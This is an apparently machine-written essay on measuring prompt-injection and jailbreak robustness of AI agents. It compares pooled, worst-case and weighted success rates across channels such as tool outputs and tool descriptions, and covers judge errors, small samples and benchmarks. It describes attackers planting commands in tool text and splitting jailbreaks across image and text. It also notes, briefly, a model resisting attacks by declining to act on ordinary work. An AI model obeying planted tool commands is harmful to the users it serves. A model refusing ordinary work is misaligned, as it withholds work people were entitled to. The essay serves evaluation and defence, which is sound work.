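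Pooling also gives the attacker more attempts. Trying each of two channels once gives two attempts per case, and two attempts through email alone might have worked just as well. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It re-examines a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The study counted the new method as successful on a request if any of 392 answers complied, but allowed the older method only one answer. A request with only a 1% chance of a compliant answer per try would produce at least one in 392 tries 98% of the time.

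They then gave Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests from another study, 50 times each, with its randomness set high. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests, whereas the other study had reported 31% when the model answered each request once. A fair test of whether a second channel helps the attacker would therefore compare one attempt through each channel with two attempts through the better one.

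The same name can also refer to different figures. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one jailbreak study used "Top-1" for the share of requests broken by any of several attacks, while another used it for the success rate of the single best attack. In the terms of the table above, the first is a pooled rate and the second is a worst-case rate, both taken over attacks instead of channels.

### GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash under each summary

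Sakib and colleagues put the same command in a tool's output and in its description, and found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash had opposite weaknesses. The averages and limits in the table below come from their published rates.

| Summary | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-3-Flash | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs only | 54.9% | 8.8% | Gemini-3-Flash |
| Tool descriptions only | 6.8% | 74.6% | GPT-4.1 |
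| Equal average | 30.8% | 41.7% | GPT-4.1 |
| Worst-case rate | 54.9% | 74.6% | GPT-4.1 |
| Pooled rate | 54.9% to 61.7% | 74.6% to 78.9% | GPT-4.1 |

A benchmark that puts its attacks only in tool outputs would rank Gemini-3-Flash far ahead of GPT-4.1, but every summary that treats descriptions as equally important ranks GPT-4.1 higher.

The paper doesn't give results for individual cases, so only limits on the pooled rates are available. For Gemini-3-Flash, the upper limit is lower than the sum of the two averages (83.4%) because its two rates in the Slack suite add up to 118%, and the pooled rate there can't exceed 100%. The limits are enough to rank these two models, but not every pair. DeepSeek-V3's pooled rate is between 51.6% and 81.4%, and Mistral-Large's is between 61.6% and 91.1%. Mistral-Large is weaker on both channels, but it could have the lower pooled rate if its failures overlap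 more.

With a weighted average, the order depends on where attacks come from. If a share w of them comes through outputs, the two averages are

GPT-4.1: 54.9w + 6.8(1 − w)

Gemini-3-Flash: 8.8w + 74.6(1 − w).

Both models have a rate of about 35% when w is about 0.60. Gemini-3-Flash is safer for a company that receives more than 60% of its attacks through outputs, and GPT-4.1 is safer for one that receives fewer.

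This threshold depends on the agent's work. It is between 55% and 57% in the banking, travel and Slack suites, but 79% in the workspace suite, whose email, calendar and files most resemble the office assistant's. The workspace figure is higher because GPT-4.1 resists attacks through outputs much better there than in the other suites. A company that used the overall threshold for an office assistant could pick the wrong model.

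### Averaging first or taking the maximum first

A "worst-case rate" can mean different things when the results cover several kinds of work. These are Sakib and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-32B.

| Suite | Cases | Tool output | Tool description | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 49.3% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Slack | 105 | 81.9% | 67.6% | 81.9% |
| Travel | 42 | 47.6% | 35.7% | 47.6% |
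| Workspace | 112 | 2.7% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Average of the suites | | 45.4% | 44.6% | 51.2% |

The worst-case rate is 45.4% if testers average each channel over the suites and then take the larger average, which fits an attacker who uses the same channel everywhere. It is 51.2% if they take the higher rate in each suite and then average, which fits an attacker who switches channels to suit the agent's work. An attacker who could switch for each case would reach the pooled rate, which is between 51.2% and 75.5%. Taking the maximum at an earlier step can raise the result but never lower it.

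Averaging over suites gives a travel case almost three times the weight of a workspace case, because the travel suite has fewer cases. If every case counts equally, Qwen3-32B fails 180 of 403 cases through outputs (44.7%) and 189 of 403 through descriptions (46.9%), so its weaker channel is descriptions, whereas the suite average makes it outputs. Neither method is wrong, but two testers with the same data could name different channels as the weaker one.

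The choice of summary also affects how many other models rank. When Sakib and colleagues ranked their 13 models by the worst channel in each suite instead of by outputs alone, 15 of the 78 pairs (19.2%) changed order. This is fewer than the 35 pairs that changed order between the output and description rankings, because outputs were already the worse channel for most models.

### What small samples hide

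None of the 25 attacks on GPT-4o-mini through tool descriptions in the Slack suite succeeded. If the true success rate were p, the chance of no successes in 25 independent trials would be (1 − p)<sup>25</sup>. That chance falls below 5% only when p is above 11.3%, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. To rule out a true rate of 1% by the same standard, testers would need about 300 trials without a success.

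Repeated runs of the same scenario may add little information. Each rate in Sakib and colleagues' small replication comes from four scenarios run five times each. Six of the eight published rates are multiples of 25%, which we would expect if all five runs of a scenario usually gave the same result. The 20 runs behind each rate may therefore give little more information than four would.

Sakib and colleagues find that testing outputs alone understates the risk by 9.1 points on average. They give an interval of 1.6 to 21.1 in the main text, where they resampled whole models, and 4.4 to 14.3 in an appendix, apparently from resampling combinations of model and suite. The right interval depends on the claim, and applying the average to untested models requires the wider one.

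Worst-case rates are also biased upward, because they take the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose five channels all have a true success rate of 10%. The highest measured rate will average about 17% if testers run 25 cases on each channel, and just under 12% if they run 400. A company that tests more channels with small samples would therefore tend to report a higher worst-case rate than an equally safe but less thorough competitor.

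Testers can avoid this bias by using some of the cases to choose the weakest channel and the rest to measure it. Sakib and colleagues did something similar when they measured each model on a suite they hadn't used to choose its channel. The success rate was 2.5 points lower than when the channel was chosen with hindsight, partly because they sometimes chose the wrong channel and partly because noise makes the hindsight figure too high.

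The pooled rate counts outcomes case by case instead of picking the highest of several averages, so it doesn't have this bias. But it is very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If no attack ever works and the judge wrongly reports success 5% of the time, independently on each of five channels, the pooled rate will be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%.

Judge errors can also distort a comparison between channels. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

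tα + f(1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if t and f are 90% and 30% on one system and 76% and 16% on the other. The same could happen with two channels, for example if a judge is better at grading answers to typed requests than answers to spoken ones. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal it, so testers need to check both kinds of error on each channel.

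### Attackers choose the weakest channel

The case for a worst-case or pooled rate is that attackers don't spread their efforts evenly. If a hostile toolmaker learns that an assistant obeys instructions in tool descriptions but ignores them in tool outputs, the toolmaker will put every later attack in a description. All the weight in the weighted average A then moves to the channel with the highest rate, and A equals the worst-case rate W. An average based on last year's attacks would be out of date as soon as attackers reacted to it.

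Tramèr and Boneh (2019) faced the same question with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, they tested classifiers against several ways of altering an image, including tiny changes to every pixel and small rotations and shifts. They defined an average error rate across the kinds of change and a pooled rate, in which the attacker uses the most harmful change for each image. They considered the average less appropriate for security.

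In one of their results, a classifier of handwritten digits, trained to withstand tiny pixel changes, got 91.4% of the images right under that attack. Its accuracy averaged 45.8% across pixel changes and rotations, which might look like moderate robustness. When the attacker could choose between the two for each image, its accuracy was 0.2%.

The failures overlapped much more in classifiers trained against both kinds of change. The best one for digits had an average accuracy of 87.6%, and 83.8% against an attacker free to choose the kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that most images were safe from either every kind of change or none. If language models behaved the same way, the pooled rate would usually be close to the worst-case rate, but testers would need results for individual cases to check this.

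An attacker who combines attacks can exceed even the pooled rate. When the attacker combined a partial rotation with partial pixel changes in one image, the digit classifier's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Jailbreaks that split a request between channels can have the same effect. Against LLaVA, FigStep succeeded 60% of the time as typed text and 4% as an image alone, so the pooled rate of those two attacks was at most 64%, but the image and typed message together succeeded 92% of the time. Testers have to treat such a combination as a separate attack.

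*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned pooling into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four different attacks on each image, all limited to the same kind of change, and counts the image as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published classifiers and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, counting results from a version of the test that needs slightly more computation. Accuracy fell by more than ten points for 13 of the classifiers. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

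Later practice followed that advice. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed two figures for each of more than 120 defences, one from AutoAttack and one from the best attack known at the time. The AutoAttack figure makes the defences comparable, while the other can reflect attacks adapted to a single defence. Language-model benchmarks could do the same by publishing two figures for each channel, one from a pool of several attacks and one from the best adapted attack.

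The main weakness of a worst-case rate is that real attackers can't use every channel. A supplier can email the office assistant or send it a scan, but can't edit the description of its payment tool. A worst case over all channels would treat the supplier as able to edit that description, though only the toolmaker can. Testers can fix this by taking the worst case over only the channels that each type of attacker can reach, and publishing a separate figure for each type.

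The list of channels must also be fixed in advance. Testing another channel can raise the worst-case and pooled rates but never lower them, so a company that tests two channels may look safer than one that tests six. Companies therefore have an incentive to test fewer channels, unless all of them must mark the ones they didn't test.

### Companies expose different channels

A company that writes all its own tool descriptions has little reason to worry about Gemini-3-Flash's 74.6% rate in that channel. If it chose by worst-case rate, it would pick GPT-4.1, which obeyed commands in tool outputs six times as often as Gemini-3-Flash. The best argument for a table by channel is that each buyer can ignore the channels its product doesn't have. A security team can also use the table to see where to add protection.

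A weighted average requires knowing what share of attacks comes through each channel, and hardly anyone knows this. Public incident records can't be used to work it out because they don't count failed attacks. A company may know from its logs how much email its assistant reads, but that doesn't show how many of those emails contain attacks.

A weighted average can also rise when a system becomes safer. Suppose a company's GPT-4.1 system faces 50 attacks through tool outputs and 50 through tool descriptions, and about 31 succeed in total. The company then closes the description channel by rewriting every outside tool's description itself. About 27 attacks still succeed, all through outputs, but the success rate rises from 30.8% to 54.9% because the average no longer includes the description attacks, most of which failed. A company that uses weights should therefore also report the expected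 number of successful attacks, which is the sum of each channel's success rate times the number of attacks expected through it.

Buyers can do some of the testing themselves. Sakib and colleagues simulated a tester who tries a few pairs of user task and attacker's goal through both channels, then uses the channel that looks weaker for the remaining cases. With five pairs, the attack success rate was 44.1%, which is 73% of the way from the rate for always using outputs to the rate for knowing the weaker channel in advance. With one pair, it was 42% of the way. A buyer can therefore often find a model's weaker channel with about ten runs, but would need far more to measure the attack success rate.

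A single rate can also hide differences between attacks that take one message and attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared the two and found that their success rates differed by up to 34.74 percentage points in one direction (Nova Lite) and 55.25 in the other (Gemini 3 Pro). A full table by channel, conversation length and attacker's goal would soon have more cells than anyone could test properly or read, and companies could still highlight the most flattering ones.

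### Buyers and regulators need comparable figures

A regulator that wants to set a limit on attack success, or a buyer who wants to rank 50 models, needs every company to report the same summary figure. Without an agreed figure, each company can choose the summary that suits its product. Even an imperfect figure can also show whether models are improving, as long as it is calculated the same way each time.

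Several organisations now publish such figures. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists purchasers, standards organisations and government bodies among the users of its AILuminate benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index is useful for comparing chat models, but it will not cover malicious tool calls until a later version, so it gives a buyer little information about planted commands.

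FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports robustness as a price. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A price can cover several channels without weighting them, because the cheapest route sets it.

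The companies are also looking for a shared scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Such a rating describes the attack, so buyers would still need an attack success rate for each model.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. The main result for each group of models is a single figure, the "Resilience Gap", which is the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests minus the share after testers rewrite those requests as jailbreaks. Across 39 open models that accept text, the safe share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. Across five vision-language models, it fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, a gap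 of 25.3 points.

Goel and colleagues grade text separately from text with images. The two tests use different requests and tactics, so comparing their gaps doesn't show that images are the weaker channel. Within each test, they weight all jailbreak tactics equally. They note that a few tactics have a major effect on the score and that including weaker ones dampens it. In the image test, one of the two tactics worked every time on one model and never on another.

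They also state that the score isn't an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A pooled rate would come closer to measuring risk, and it can be calculated from the results the benchmark already records for every tactic on every request.

A gap can also be small because the models already give many unsafe answers to plain requests. This happened with sexual content, which has the smallest gap of the 12 kinds of harm in the text test, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses under attack, at 52.9%. The letter-style grades have a different weakness. Most of them depend on how a system's share of unsafe responses compares with that of a chosen reference model, so changing the reference can change a system's grade even if its answers stay the same.

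The judge adds more uncertainty. On a labelled set of responses that the testers had built with jailbreaks, it flagged 29.7% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 17.1% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, it should have flagged at least 29.7% of the responses to plain requests, even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 20.1%. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on plain requests than on the labelled set, so part of the 19.8-point gap may come from the judge's errors.

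The judge flagged 39.9% of responses under attack as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula would give a true unsafe share of about 19%, if the judge's error rates on the labelled set also apply to these responses. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't yet accurate enough for a full release. They designed this version to test the method and withheld the models' names, so nobody can use it to choose a product.

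Models can be compared without reducing their robustness to a single figure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model a separate rate for each benchmark and states the attempt budget. For example, a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance on biological weapons. Readers can compare models on either hazard without accepting someone else's weighting of the two.

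### A complete claim

If a company publishes a table by channel and keeps the result of every case, a buyer can apply its own weights, a security team can find the weakest channel, and a regulator can require one standard figure. The most useful standard would be the pooled rate for each type of attacker, over the channels that attacker can reach and with the total number of attempts fixed. This rate matches how attackers behave, and testers can't change it by averaging the same set of cases in a different order. An overall average is harder to defend because the ranking of two models can reverse when the weights change.

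Any of these figures should also come with a measure of how much ordinary work the agent completes, because a model can resist attacks by not acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 often did this under its default prompt in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Here is such a claim for Gemini-3-Flash, filled in with Sakib and colleagues' results. The margins of error and the limits on the pooled rate are calculated from their published counts.

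| Item | Claim |
|---|---|
| System | Gemini-3-Flash, preview version, at temperature zero, doing banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in AgentDojo |
| Attacker's access | An outside toolmaker who controls the description and output of a connected tool, but not the user's message or the system prompt |
| Success through tool outputs | 8.8%, give or take 3 points (403 cases; 2.7% to 20.0% by suite) |
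| Success through tool descriptions | 74.6%, give or take 5 points (403 cases; 53.6% to 98.1% by suite) |
| Worst-case rate | 74.6%, by averages over the suites or by the worse channel in each suite |
| Pooled rate | Between 74.6% and 78.9%; the exact figure requires the results of single cases |
| Adaptation | None; one fixed wording, the same for both channels and all models, so a determined attacker may do better |
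| Attempt budget | One attempt per case on each channel, or two per case for the pooled rate |
| Safeguards | None added by the testers |
| Utility | Not reported for this model, so the claim is incomplete; three models completed 64.6% of ordinary banking tasks without a defence |
| Untested channels | User's message, retrieved documents, images, speech, memory, parts of a tool's specification other than its description, and outsiders' text inside a legitimate tool's output |
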